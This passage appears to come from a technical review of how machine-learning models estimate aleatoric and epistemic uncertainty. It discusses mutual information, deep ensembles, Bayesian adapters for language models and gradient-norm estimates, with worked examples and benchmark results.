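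An extreme case shows how an observation can add epistemic uncertainty. Suppose J and Y are independent fair bits, and a sensor reports whether they are equal. Before the report, knowing J would not help predict Y, so their mutual information is zero. After the report, knowing J would determine Y, so their mutual information is ln 2. The total entropy of Y is ln 2 both before and after, so the report has turned all the aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty.

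Young found a milder version in an experiment with Gaussian processes. Two hypotheses about a function were identical between −3 and 3, the range that contained all the training inputs, but one allowed larger values outside it. At x = 4, the mutual information between the correct hypothesis and the answer rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 training points to 0.01446 with 32, increasing at every step in between. Without a real effect, the chance of a result this consistent was below one in a billion. More data sharpened each hypothesis's prediction just outside the range, which made the difference between the hypotheses matter more. At x = 8, which was too far from the training points for them to constrain the function much, the mutual information stayed at 0.1155 nats.

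The rise is a quarter of a very small number, and it depends on what counts as the unknown. In this experiment, J indicates only which hypothesis is right, so uncertainty about the function's value under each hypothesis counts as aleatoric. If the unknown instead includes every weight of a network, and the training labels add no information about the answer once the weights are known, then the aleatoric term stays the same on average as data arrive. The total entropy can't rise on average, so the mutual information can't either. For an exact Bayesian network of the usual kind, familiar data may not reduce epistemic uncertainty about an unfamiliar question, but they don't increase it on average.

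The theorem also suggests a test. If familiar data can't identify J, epistemic uncertainty should never fall as the training set grows, so a significant fall is evidence that the data can identify J. Young compared the mutual information at 2 training points with its value at 24. He found no significant fall in ten tests with the two hypotheses above, and a significant fall in all ten tests with hypotheses that could be distinguished from the data. A flat curve is only weak evidence that the data can't identify J, since the uncertainty may be falling slowly. With another pair of hypotheses, which differed in how quickly the function varied, the mutual information rose until about 12 training points and then declined. The test also needs an accurate value for the mutual information, which is available in constructed problems like these but seldom for a real network.

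### What unlimited data settle

In the thought experiment by Li and colleagues, unlimited in-distribution data collapse the posterior onto one setting of the weights, and epistemic uncertainty disappears for every input. In Young's example, it remains at X = 1 no matter how much data is collected. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the training data can identify.

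If the model class contains the truth, unlimited data eliminate every model that gives the wrong label probabilities on the training inputs. The remaining models agree on those inputs but may disagree at a new one. In the straight-line example, they agree even at x = 1,000. In the hidden-bit example, the two remaining models disagree at X = 1, and the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. Unlimited data therefore leave some uncertainty at X = 1, and the prior determines how much. If the prior had favoured one value of J by 99 to 1, the mutual information there would have stayed at 0.056 nats instead of 0.693.

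Large networks usually have some freedom of this second sort, for example in the weights attached to the black corner pixels in MNIST, so a complete collapse is a strong assumption. The straight line alone is enough to establish Li and colleagues' main conclusion without this assumption.

Their claim that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detection as data accumulate does depend on the collapse. In the house-price example, detection improves with data. Before any data, the variance is 2 at the familiar input (1, 1) and 1 at the unfamiliar input (1, 0), which is the wrong order. After 100 examples, the variances are 0.010 and 0.502. Li and colleagues saw detection deteriorate, but their network's fixed features had removed most of the freedom that could have kept the uncertainty from collapsing.

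### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few words for the quantities researchers want to discuss. For instance, they find that Kendall and Gal's 2017 paper uses "aleatoric" for the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data and the average entropy of the model's predictions, which need not be equal. They propose starting with a decision instead.

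Someone has to choose an action a without knowing the outcome z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) gives the cost of each combination. If p is the model's distribution over outcomes, its uncertainty is the expected loss of the action that looks best under p:

h[p] = minₐ E_p[ℓ(a, z)]

If the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the log loss, h is the entropy. Other decisions give other measures. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, where missing the disease has a loss of 10 and treating unnecessarily has a loss of 1. If the probability of disease is 50 per cent, the doctor should treat, and the expected loss is 0.5. If it is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, treating and waiting both have an expected loss of about 0.91. The doctor's uncertainty for this decision is highest at that point, whereas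 entropy is highest at 50 per cent.

The reducible part is the expected fall in h after m new observations:

expected reduction = h[pₙ] − E(h[pₙ₊ₘ])

where pₙ is the prediction after n observations and E averages over the new data. Letting m grow without limit gives the total reducible uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible. The definition requires a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data. It doesn't require a distribution over weights, so it also applies to methods that aren't Bayesian. In Young's first example, with log loss, the expected reduction is zero if the policy samples only at X = 0 and ln 2 if it takes one label at X = 1, so this account has no trouble with the hidden bit.

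Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish the model's uncertainty from its performance and from the spread of the real answers. The table shows why, for a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. All figures are in nats, under log loss.

| True probability of "yes" | Model's uncertainty | Spread of the real answers | Model's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 1.204 |
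| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 2.083 |

The model's uncertainty is the same in every row, and only a comparison with real answers can show which row applies.

They then reconsider mutual information. If the posterior will eventually settle on one model, mutual information is the learner's best estimate of how far the entropy of its prediction will fall with unlimited data. This estimate can be far off. Suppose two equally plausible models give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The averaged prediction is 0.7, its entropy is 0.611 nats, and the mutual information is 0.102. The entropy eventually falls by 0.286 if the posterior settles on 0.9, or rises by 0.082 if it settles on 0.5. The mutual information is the average of these two changes, with the rise counted as a negative fall. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is also an average, 0.509, while the true figure is either 0.325 or 0.693.

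The error is larger when the model's beliefs are far from reality. For a coin that always lands heads, a learner with a uniform belief starts with a mutual information of 0.19 nats, but further tosses will remove all 0.69 nats of its uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues point to results from two earlier papers where assuming that all the entropy was reducible would have been more accurate. In their own tests, on models simple enough for exact calculation, the error started large and shrank as the number of observations grew from 1 to 1,000.

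Mutual information was still better than plain entropy at choosing which examples to label, even in experiments where entropy better estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. Their explanation is that mutual information more closely tracks how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters, which is more relevant because labelling proceeds a few examples at a time. They don't claim that the pattern holds in general.

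The decision-based account also has practical difficulties. Nobody has unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction from a limited number of new observations. This usually requires simulating those observations with the current model, and the simulation will be least reliable where the model is most mistaken. The account also requires a loss, and the builders of a general-purpose classifier may not know what decisions others will make with it.

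### The case for keeping the two words

Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) reply to the critics in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. As Alamri and colleagues summarise it, their argument is that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is always relative to a stated modelling setup. The setup specifies what may change, such as the amount of data, the features or the class of models. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. They blame the dichotomy's supposed failures on the particular mathematics researchers have used to express it.

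This answers several of the objections. The learner with only 0 and 1 left shows that two measures of epistemic uncertainty conflict, but the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can still be sound. Two of its defenders, Sale and Hüllermeier, had questioned the mutual information measure in their paper with Wimmer. The error of the line fitted to the parabola is aleatoric if the model must be a line and epistemic if a curve is allowed.

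An experiment by Alamri and colleagues shows the same dependence on the setup. They trained classifiers on a problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. With 20,000 examples, networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. Widening the networks removed this excess uncertainty, but more data would not have, so an observer who varied only the data would have attributed it to noise. With 200 examples, widening the networks eventually made them overconfident, and the predictions were closest to the truth at an intermediate width. In another test, a flexible network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it both more uncertain and more accurate. So even when the setup is fully specified, extra data may not lower the model's uncertainty.

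The setup can also change during use, as in Kirchhof and colleagues' example of a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. From the conversation so far, its uncertainty about the right answer may be irreducible, but the answer to one more question could remove it. They adapt the case from the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who conclude that modellers choose the label to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two words but ask anyone who uses them to say exactly what they mean.

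However, not all aleatoric uncertainty depends on the choice of model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that a richer model can often explain what a simpler one treats as noise, but points out that randomness is built into standard quantum mechanics. "Aleatoric" therefore covers both noise that a given model can't explain and randomness that, according to the standard theory, no model could explain. This supports the defenders' view that the distinction is more than a convention, although more information could explain most of the noise in a photograph or a house price.

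Young anticipates this defence. If "reducible" means reducible by some kind of data, the definition fits the hidden bit, but it is no longer the definition people use. Active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind. Researchers validate an estimator by showing that its output falls as the training set grows, and at least one widely used estimator has this fall built into its formula. A defender can answer that these are mistakes in practice, which stating the setup clearly would prevent. That seems right, and it means Young, Bickford Smith and the defenders disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, since they all make reducibility depend on what someone can change.

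One remaining difference concerns the formula for mutual information. Suppose that nobody can ever collect a label at X = 1. The uncertainty there is then irreducible, so a defender who equates "irreducible" with "aleatoric" has to call it aleatoric. Yet it concerns a fixed fact that someone could know, and the standard decomposition assigns all of it to the epistemic term. A defender can keep the two categories by giving up that decomposition in such cases, and Sale and Hüllermeier, who make this defence, have shown some willingness to do so. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, they and Hofman let the task determine the measure. They find that when a model may decline to answer, the best measure of uncertainty is derived from the loss that scores its answers, which need not be the log loss behind mutual information.

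## What ensembles and other practical estimates measure

Practitioners estimate mutual information from a few networks or dropout samples, so the estimate can be wrong even if mutual information is the right quantity to measure.

### How ensembles earned their reputation

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. The method is well regarded in large part because of a 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which compared a range of methods on shifted data. According to Aldomà and colleagues' summary of the results, every method signalled the shift poorly, but an ensemble of only five networks did best.

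Part of an ensemble's advantage comes from averaging, which helps whether or not the members' disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct answer, their log losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with an average of 1.204. The averaged prediction of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.693. Its log loss can never be higher than the members' average loss, so a good score for the averaged prediction is weak evidence that the ensemble's estimate of mutual information is accurate.

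*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, all with the same network design. Many of the methods have several ways to turn their outputs into a single score, and the benchmark used the one that worked best for each task. The table gives the ranks of a five-network ensemble and of one ordinary network. Evidential networks, which did best on two of the tasks, directly output a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities.

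| Task | Deep ensemble | One ordinary network | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect corrupted images | 3rd | 15th | Mahalanobis distance |
| Rank the network's own errors | 3rd | 10th | Evidential network |
| Stay accurate by declining doubtful images | 1st | 6th | Deep ensemble |
| Match disagreement among human annotators | 3rd | 12th | Evidential network |
| Give calibrated probabilities | 6th | 14th | Laplace approximation |

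No other method did as consistently well, but the margins were often small. Most methods had an AUROC for ranking errors within 0.014 of the ordinary network's. When the networks could decline to classify doubtful images, most methods scored within 0.03 of one another on a scale with a maximum of 1. The evidential networks led at ranking errors but classified less accurately, and their lead disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy from every method.

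Such results also depended on the dataset in the benchmark. As corruption of the ImageNet images increased, accuracy fell below 25 per cent, but the methods ranked errors almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, they ranked errors less well as accuracy fell. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the correlation between the methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was below 0.5.

These results support using ensembles to improve predictions and to decide when to decline to answer. They don't show that disagreement between ensemble members measures epistemic uncertainty, because another score often worked better for a given task.

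### When every member learns to hedge

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young proves two theorems about what ensembles measure instead. One concerns networks trained on many simulated datasets to make predictions from a new one. The training data include answers to the questions the network will later be asked, but the hidden facts behind those answers vary between datasets.

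In the example with the hidden bit, suppose the label at X = 1 matches the bit nine times in ten. A network that has no information about the bit's current value minimises its expected log loss only by giving "yes" a probability of 0.5. Every sufficiently trained member of an ensemble therefore converges on 0.5, whatever its random start. Their disagreement goes to zero, while the true epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats.

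Young confirmed this with ensembles of eight small networks. Their mutual information was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000. The early figure was no more justified than the late one, because it reflected differences between the networks' random initializations that training had not yet removed.

In an ensemble that sampled the posterior correctly, about half the members would have predicted 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Both ensembles give the same averaged prediction and the same total entropy, but almost all of that entropy counts as aleatoric in the fully trained one. Each of its members has already averaged over the two possibilities, so uncertainty about the hidden bit appears in the entropy of the individual predictions and not in the differences between them.

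The theorem assumes that the networks can represent the best prediction, that this prediction is unique, and that training finds it. Ordinary deep ensembles usually don't meet the uniqueness condition, because many functions fit the same dataset equally well.

### When the random start decides

Young's other theorem covers this case in a linear model with more weights than training examples and no noise. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that the training inputs span, so whatever part of the random start lies outside those directions survives training. If the starting weights are independent with variance α², then

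variance of the ensemble's predictions at x = α² · |Px|²

where Px is the part of x perpendicular to every training input. For a Gaussian prior with variance τ² on each weight, the exact posterior variance is τ² · |Px|². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is a setting that engineers choose to make training work well, not to express a belief.

In an experiment with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the formula predicted the ensemble's variance with a median error of 1.9 per cent across starting scales that differed by a factor of about 300. The ensemble's variance was correct only where α equalled τ.

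Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. That is partly too strong for this model, because the factor (α/τ)² is the same at every input. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs exactly as the posterior does, and an AUROC would be unaffected. The scaling error matters when comparing the variance with the noise, setting a threshold in advance or estimating how much a new measurement would help.

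The house-price model shows how much the details of training matter. The next table gives the variance of the predictions after 100 examples with equal numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, with the prior variance and noise variance both set to 1.

| Method | Familiar (1, 1) | Unfamiliar (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.010 | 0.502 |
| Ensemble, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Ensemble, α = 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
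| Ensemble, α = 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Ensemble with a penalty on large weights | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble with randomised priors | 0.010 | 0.502 |

The usual penalty on large weights makes the two weights equal whatever their starting values, which removes the disagreement. The same kind of collapse happened in the hidden-bit experiment, but there the data caused it.

The bottom row uses a repair that Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer described in 2018. Each member draws its own weights w̃ from the prior and its own noisy copy of the training labels. It then minimises

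Σ (noisy label − prediction)² / σ² + |w − w̃|² / τ²

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The penalty pulls each member towards its own draw from the prior instead of towards zero. In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, every solution is then an exact sample from the posterior. Both sources of randomness are necessary. Without the added label noise, the variance at (1, 1) would be only 0.00005, although the variance at (1, 0) would hardly change.

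Diaz-Bone and colleagues apply the same idea to neural networks by using fixed random functions. The exact guarantee no longer holds, because the network isn't linear in its weights. Any flaw in the prior also affects the repair, as happened with their random ReLU functions.

### Two estimates that rise and fall together

If uncertainty about the model can end up in the average entropy, the two parts of the standard decomposition may not measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this with 12 methods that produce a distribution over predictions, including ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations. They ranked the ImageNet test images by each method's aleatoric estimate and by its epistemic estimate, and the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across methods. On CIFAR-10, 11 of the 12 correlations were at least 0.88. Adding corrupted images, which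 should increase epistemic uncertainty in particular, barely lowered the correlations on ImageNet.

Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is unavoidable. Ambiguous images are comparatively rare in ImageNet, so networks are also trained on fewer of them. To estimate the size of this effect, the researchers compared the methods' epistemic estimates with actual disagreement among human annotators, and found correlations of at most 0.45. The formula also adds to the correlation, because neither part can exceed the total entropy. If an ensemble is almost sure of an answer and the total is 0.02 nats, both parts are at most 0.02, so easy images come near the bottom of both rankings even with an exact posterior.

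More surprisingly, the aleatoric estimate was almost always better than the epistemic one at detecting the corrupted images. One possible explanation is that the individual networks gave hedged predictions on these images, as they did in the hidden-bit experiment. Another is that corruption makes some images truly harder to identify, in which case a higher aleatoric estimate is correct. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only covariate shift, not new kinds of object.

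Aldomà and colleagues found a similar pattern with house numbers. They trained five simple convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80 per cent CIFAR-10 images and 20 per cent street-view house numbers. House numbers made up a larger share of the images with higher total entropy, but their epistemic estimates were not systematically higher than those of CIFAR-10 images. Among images with similar aleatoric estimates, the average epistemic estimate fell as the researchers increased the proportion of house numbers. The epistemic estimate was also less effective for deciding which images to discard than either the aleatoric estimate or the top softmax probability.

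These networks were weak, classifying only about 68 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In the comparison by Postels and colleagues, an ensemble detected the same house numbers with an AUROC of 0.937. Disagreement can therefore fail on a standard pair of datasets, but the test does not show that it usually does.

Aldomà and colleagues also point out that the mutual information of an ensemble of M equally weighted members can't exceed ln M. This is because mutual information measures how much an answer would reveal about which member produced it, and a choice among M members has an entropy of at most ln M. For five members, the limit is 1.61 nats, while total entropy can reach 2.30 nats with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand. The researchers argue that inputs with quite different degrees of unfamiliarity may therefore get similar scores.

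This limit probably explains little of the poor detection. An ensemble of five reaches it only if each member is certain of a different class. For a yes-or-no question, two members can already reach the overall maximum of ln 2. Adding members raises the limit but doesn't help if they all make the same confident mistake.

A more promising way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to measure one from features and the other from outputs. Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between the Mahalanobis distance between features and the entropy of an ordinary network's output. However, the distance score had an unfair advantage in detecting corrupted images. Its developers' method trains it on examples of unfamiliar inputs, and the benchmark used examples with the same level of corruption as the test images. The advantage disappeared at the next level of corruption.

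### Larger networks, less disagreement

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks had lower epistemic uncertainty, although one might expect it to be higher because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, and single networks with Monte Carlo dropout, varying the width of the hidden layers and the number of training images.

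On MNIST digits, mutual information fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was low for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected it to be highest. They call this region the hole. The hole also appeared to affect a convolutional design. In an ensemble of ten such networks, uncertainty rose with the number of training images up to about a thousand, then began to fall.

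The hole affected how well networks detected house numbers as unfamiliar. Large networks trained on many CIFAR-10 images detected them well, but large networks trained on few images had an AUROC below 0.5, so they usually rated familiar images as more uncertain than house numbers. Small networks trained on many images also scored below 0.5, and Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why.

Only some of these results clearly show a fault in the estimates. Epistemic uncertainty need not rise with the number of weights. With a suitably scaled prior, a network approaches a fixed Gaussian process as it gets wider, so its uncertainty levels off. The rise with more training data is stronger evidence of a fault, because uncertainty under an exact posterior over the weights does not rise on average if the data match the prior's assumptions.

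*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers an explanation for the effect of network size, starting with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose four networks give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. Treated as four members, they have a mutual information of 0.368 nats. If we group them into two pairs that each contain a 0.9 and a 0.1, and treat each pair as one member, both pairs predict 0.5 and the mutual information is zero, because all the disagreement is now within the pairs.

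With random groups, the variance between group averages is inversely proportional to group size, so it almost disappears for large groups. Kirsch showed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Moving from 24 single networks to two groups of 12 shifted the mutual information on images of house numbers towards zero and modestly lowered the AUROC for detecting them. In a regression with only four training points, the disagreement between groups of up to 64 networks disappeared even far from the data. The same happened with groups of random forests, which average many decision trees.

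Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network resembles such a group because its layers average over many partly independent components. Two wide networks would then agree for the same reason that two large groups do. On MNIST, mutual information did fall as networks widened, while accuracy stayed about the same. But the AUROC for detecting clothing rose slightly, so the smaller scores were no worse at ranking images.

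Kirsch looked for hidden components in one wide network by training ten masks, each of which kept a different subset of the network's weights. The masks had to predict well on the training set while differing as much as possible. The ten sub-networks had nearly as much mutual information as an ensemble of separately trained wide networks, but the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network's output. The search also rewarded differences between the masks, so finding sub-networks that disagree doesn't show that the original network works by averaging them.

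Another test used image classifiers that average their features over the parts of a photograph before choosing a class. Kirsch removed this averaging, made a separate prediction for each part and treated the predictions as an ensemble. For one family of classifiers, the largest of these ensembles were better at picking out images to reject but less well calibrated, and adjusting the temperature removed much of their advantage. The predictions may also disagree for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the model, for example because one part shows a dog and another only grass.

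Kirsch accepts that these results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it. Kirsch also suggests a link to a theory of infinitely wide networks, arguing that such networks all learn the same function regardless of their random start. They do so only if their outputs before training are negligible. Otherwise, Young's formula applies with the network's gradient in place of x. Part of each member's random starting function then survives wherever the data don't constrain it, so even infinitely wide members can disagree.

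Later methods have not solved the problem in general. In 2024, Fellaji and colleagues proposed a "conflictual" loss, which pushes different members of an ensemble towards different classes. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared six classifiers, including a conflictual ensemble, on artificial data with two inputs and two classes. All six were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful. Far from the data, however, the conflictual ensemble had almost no uncertainty, like the other ReLU networks. The evidential network's uncertainty on familiar inputs rose as its training set grew, when it should have fallen.

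The networks' confidence far from the data was sometimes justified in this comparison. In the outer part of one dataset, their predictions matched the true probabilities almost perfectly, while the Gaussian process's predictions were too close to fifty-fifty. In the outer part of another dataset, the networks' predictions were wrong, and their uncertainty did not distinguish this case from the first. The comparison covers only a few simple datasets, but its results agree with the 2026 study of graph networks, in which the members of an ensemble made larger errors under shift without disagreeing more.

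### Errors that the members share

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, explain how such shared errors can be mistaken for noise. Many regression networks output both a mean and a variance. If the mean is wrong, the variance that best fits the data is

learned variance = noise variance + (error of the mean)²

Their artificial example has a rapidly oscillating curve with little noise on the left, and a smooth curve with much more noise on the right. At x = 0.2, the noise variance is 0.0016. If a network smooths over the oscillations and misses the curve by 0.5 at that point, it would learn a variance of about 0.25, nearly all of it due to its own error.

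An ensemble doesn't correct this if all its members smooth the curve in the same way. In the experiment, the members agreed on the left, where the predictions were worst, so the epistemic estimate there was low. The aleatoric estimate was far too high. Someone who trusted these estimates would conclude that the measurements were noisy and that a better model wouldn't help.

Disagreement also leaves out part of the variation between possible networks. Members of a deep ensemble share a training set, so their spread reflects only the random start, the order of the examples and other chance features of training. Jiménez and colleagues call this procedural uncertainty. They compared it with what happens when the training set changes too, by drawing 20 datasets from the same source and training networks from 10 random starts on each. The total variance splits into

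average variance between starts + variance between datasets

where the second term compares the average prediction for each dataset. The ensemble captured only the variance between starts. Training each member on a random resample of one dataset is a common way to imitate new datasets, but it still underestimated the total.

A Bayesian could object that only one dataset exists, and that the posterior should describe what remains unknown given that dataset. Variation between hypothetical datasets is different from posterior uncertainty, although the two often agree in simple models with plenty of data. Measuring this variation can also miss uncertainty that a posterior would include. For example, Nodet and George's resampling method misses such uncertainty for the house without a bathroom.

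Epistemic estimates can be far too high. With α = 10, the ensemble in the house-price table had a variance of 50, about a hundred times the exact figure. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, which is sensible when the main danger is a shared error but isn't safe in general.

### Which faults a better estimator could fix

An exact posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior, not on training time, the number of networks or how they are grouped. If an estimate changes with one of these choices, the change comes from the estimator. Clear examples are the fall from 0.231 to 0.00035 in Young's experiment, the loss of disagreement when Kirsch grouped the same 24 networks differently, and the limit of ln M.

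Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty can miss mistakes that all the plausible models share. An exact posterior over straight lines still concentrates on the wrong value for the parabola at x = 3, and networks that have all learned to recognise trucks by their proportions will still agree about the dog. The fault in these cases is in the model, or in expecting agreement to imply accuracy. The near-zero uncertainty of ReLU networks far from the data is harder to classify. The approximation may be poor, but the prior implied by the architecture may also allow little disagreement.

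If an ensemble ranks inputs correctly and only the scale is wrong, a simple correction can help. *JUCAL* adjusts a trained ensemble with two constants. One changes how confident each member is, and the other, c, stretches or shrinks the differences between the members' raw scores. For example, suppose two members score one class above another by 2 and 1, giving that class probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. Setting c = 3 keeps the average gap at 1.5 but changes the individual gaps to 3 and 0, so the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.50. The constant c has no effect where the members agree.

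The method sets both constants to minimise the log loss on held-out data. On text-classification tasks, it reduced this loss by up to 15 per cent compared with the best existing corrections. The number of labels needed to include the right answer at a given rate also fell by up to 20 per cent. In some cases, five networks corrected this way did better than 50 with an ordinary temperature correction, using a tenth of the computation.

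These gains are good evidence that the disagreement carried useful information that the uncorrected ensembles weighted badly. But they are best cases, and they concern predictions on data like the held-out set. That set can't show whether the same value of c is right for unfamiliar inputs, and no value of c can produce a warning where all the members agree.

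## Language models and learned reward models

*JUCAL* can set its constants because the held-out data resemble the data the ensemble will receive. For a large language model, it is hard to say which inputs would break that condition. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its training text may include much of what people have published. The wording of a question can be new even when thousands of pages contain the answer. Hardly any pages may answer a question that looks ordinary, and when a question involves a popular misconception, most pages may give the wrong answer.

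So a dataset that is new to the researchers may contain little that is new to the model. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Accuracy rose only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent on a widely used set of school science questions, where the model had little left to learn, but from 38.7 to 84.2 per cent on randomly generated logic circuits.

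Another way to estimate familiarity is to count how often a fact appears in the training text. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia as a stand-in for that text and found that models did better on questions whose answers appear there more often. A count works for a single fact, but it's less clear what to count when a question combines several.

### A posterior over a small adapter

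Nobody can compute a good posterior over all the weights of a large language model, so much of the Bayesian work covers only the weights that fine-tuning adds. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536. A Bayesian adapter puts a distribution over B, A or both, and averages the predictions of several samples from it.

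Methods differ in how they set the width of that distribution. BLoB learns a separate variance for every entry of A. ScalaBL learns only as many variances as the rank, which is eight per matrix here. TFB adds as much random noise to a finished adapter as it can without lowering accuracy on a reference set by more than a chosen tolerance, so its uncertainty depends more on that tolerance than on Bayes' rule.

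None of these distributions covers W₀. If the original training stored a false date in W₀ and the fine-tuning data are unrelated to it, the model will probably give the same false date with every sampled adapter.

Samplawski and colleagues compared these methods on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On one widely used set of multiple-choice questions, an ordinary adapter with temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and TFB at every model size. On another set, the Bayesian methods gave better probabilities with few training examples, but this advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

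Their test closest to claim 2 used medical images. They added noise with a standard deviation of up to 128 to pixel values between 0 and 255. At the highest noise level, the ordinary adapter still had low entropy on the images it got wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and a Laplace approximation had much higher entropy. But temperature scaling was competitive here too, and it uses a single constant with no information about which weights are plausible, so at least some of the benefit may come from softer probabilities alone.

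The Bayesian adapters did best when they were used to select their own training examples. All except Laplace reached a lower log loss than the single adapters, starting from 10 labelled examples and adding 10 at a time. Averaging lowers log loss anyway, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better-selected examples.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports the best accuracy on five of six sets of questions with shifted subject matter. A Laplace approximation fitted after training was better calibrated on familiar questions and after small shifts, but *Bayesian-LoRA* was better calibrated on three of four large shifts, including law and health. Samplawski and colleagues consider such tests a poor guide because the results depend heavily on what the base model already contains. For example, law is not a new subject for a model whose training text covered a lot of it.

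### The length of a gradient

Another approach covers all the weights but does not estimate their covariance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) starts from the linearised formula for the variance of a prediction, J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, and replaces Σ with the identity matrix. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty is then the squared length of the gradient of the answer's probability. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through an unmodified model.

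This is the equal-width assumption that wrongly ranked the two inputs in the house-price example. Grünefeld and colleagues defend it partly because the training data of most language models are unavailable, so anyone who estimates Σ has to use other text, and the choice of text distorts the result. They trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics and compared several versions of Σ with one based on all the training data. The identity matrix ranked test posts almost as the full version did, with a correlation of 0.979. Versions built from one subject area had correlations between 0.920 and 0.962, and each made its own subject look too certain.

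They also argue that Σ approaches a multiple of the identity in very large networks, since the data constrain only a small fraction of the directions in weight space. This argument is not quite conclusive, because the parameter view relies on familiar inputs having gradients that lie largely in those few constrained directions. Those directions could therefore account for most of the difference between a familiar question and an unfamiliar one.

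On small classification problems, where HMC could provide a reference, the rank correlation with that reference ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. In a series of networks of increasing size, the correlation fell and then recovered to 0.87 at about a million parameters, whereas the language models tested later have billions.

The test was whether the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Its AUROC, averaged over four models, was 0.52 on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and 0.55 on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Adding the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty raised these to 0.61 and 0.63. Prompting the model to judge its own answer gave 0.69 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 on TruthfulQA.

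Part of the difficulty is that the gradient, as in Wang and Ji's score, has a factor of p(1 − p). It shrinks as the probability p approaches 1, so a confident mistake will usually get a low score. If the log-odds are equally sensitive to the weights in two cases, the gradient's squared length is about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5.

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues followed the same estimate through the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. They used five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems and small logic puzzles. At every token, they computed the squared gradient length, p(1 − p) and the entropy, both for the next token and for the final answer. They reduced each of these six series to five numbers: its average level early, midway and late, its slope,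 and how closely it followed a straight line. They then trained a separate simple classifier for each model and set of problems to predict from these 30 numbers whether the final answer was right.

On the mathematics problems, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81, and the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80 in the best case. On the logic puzzles, it was 0.80 for one model but only 0.52 to 0.67 for the other four. The researchers note that the mathematics problems were probably in the training text and that the puzzles are more likely to be unfamiliar. For most of the models, the method therefore worked less well on the puzzles, where a warning would be more useful.

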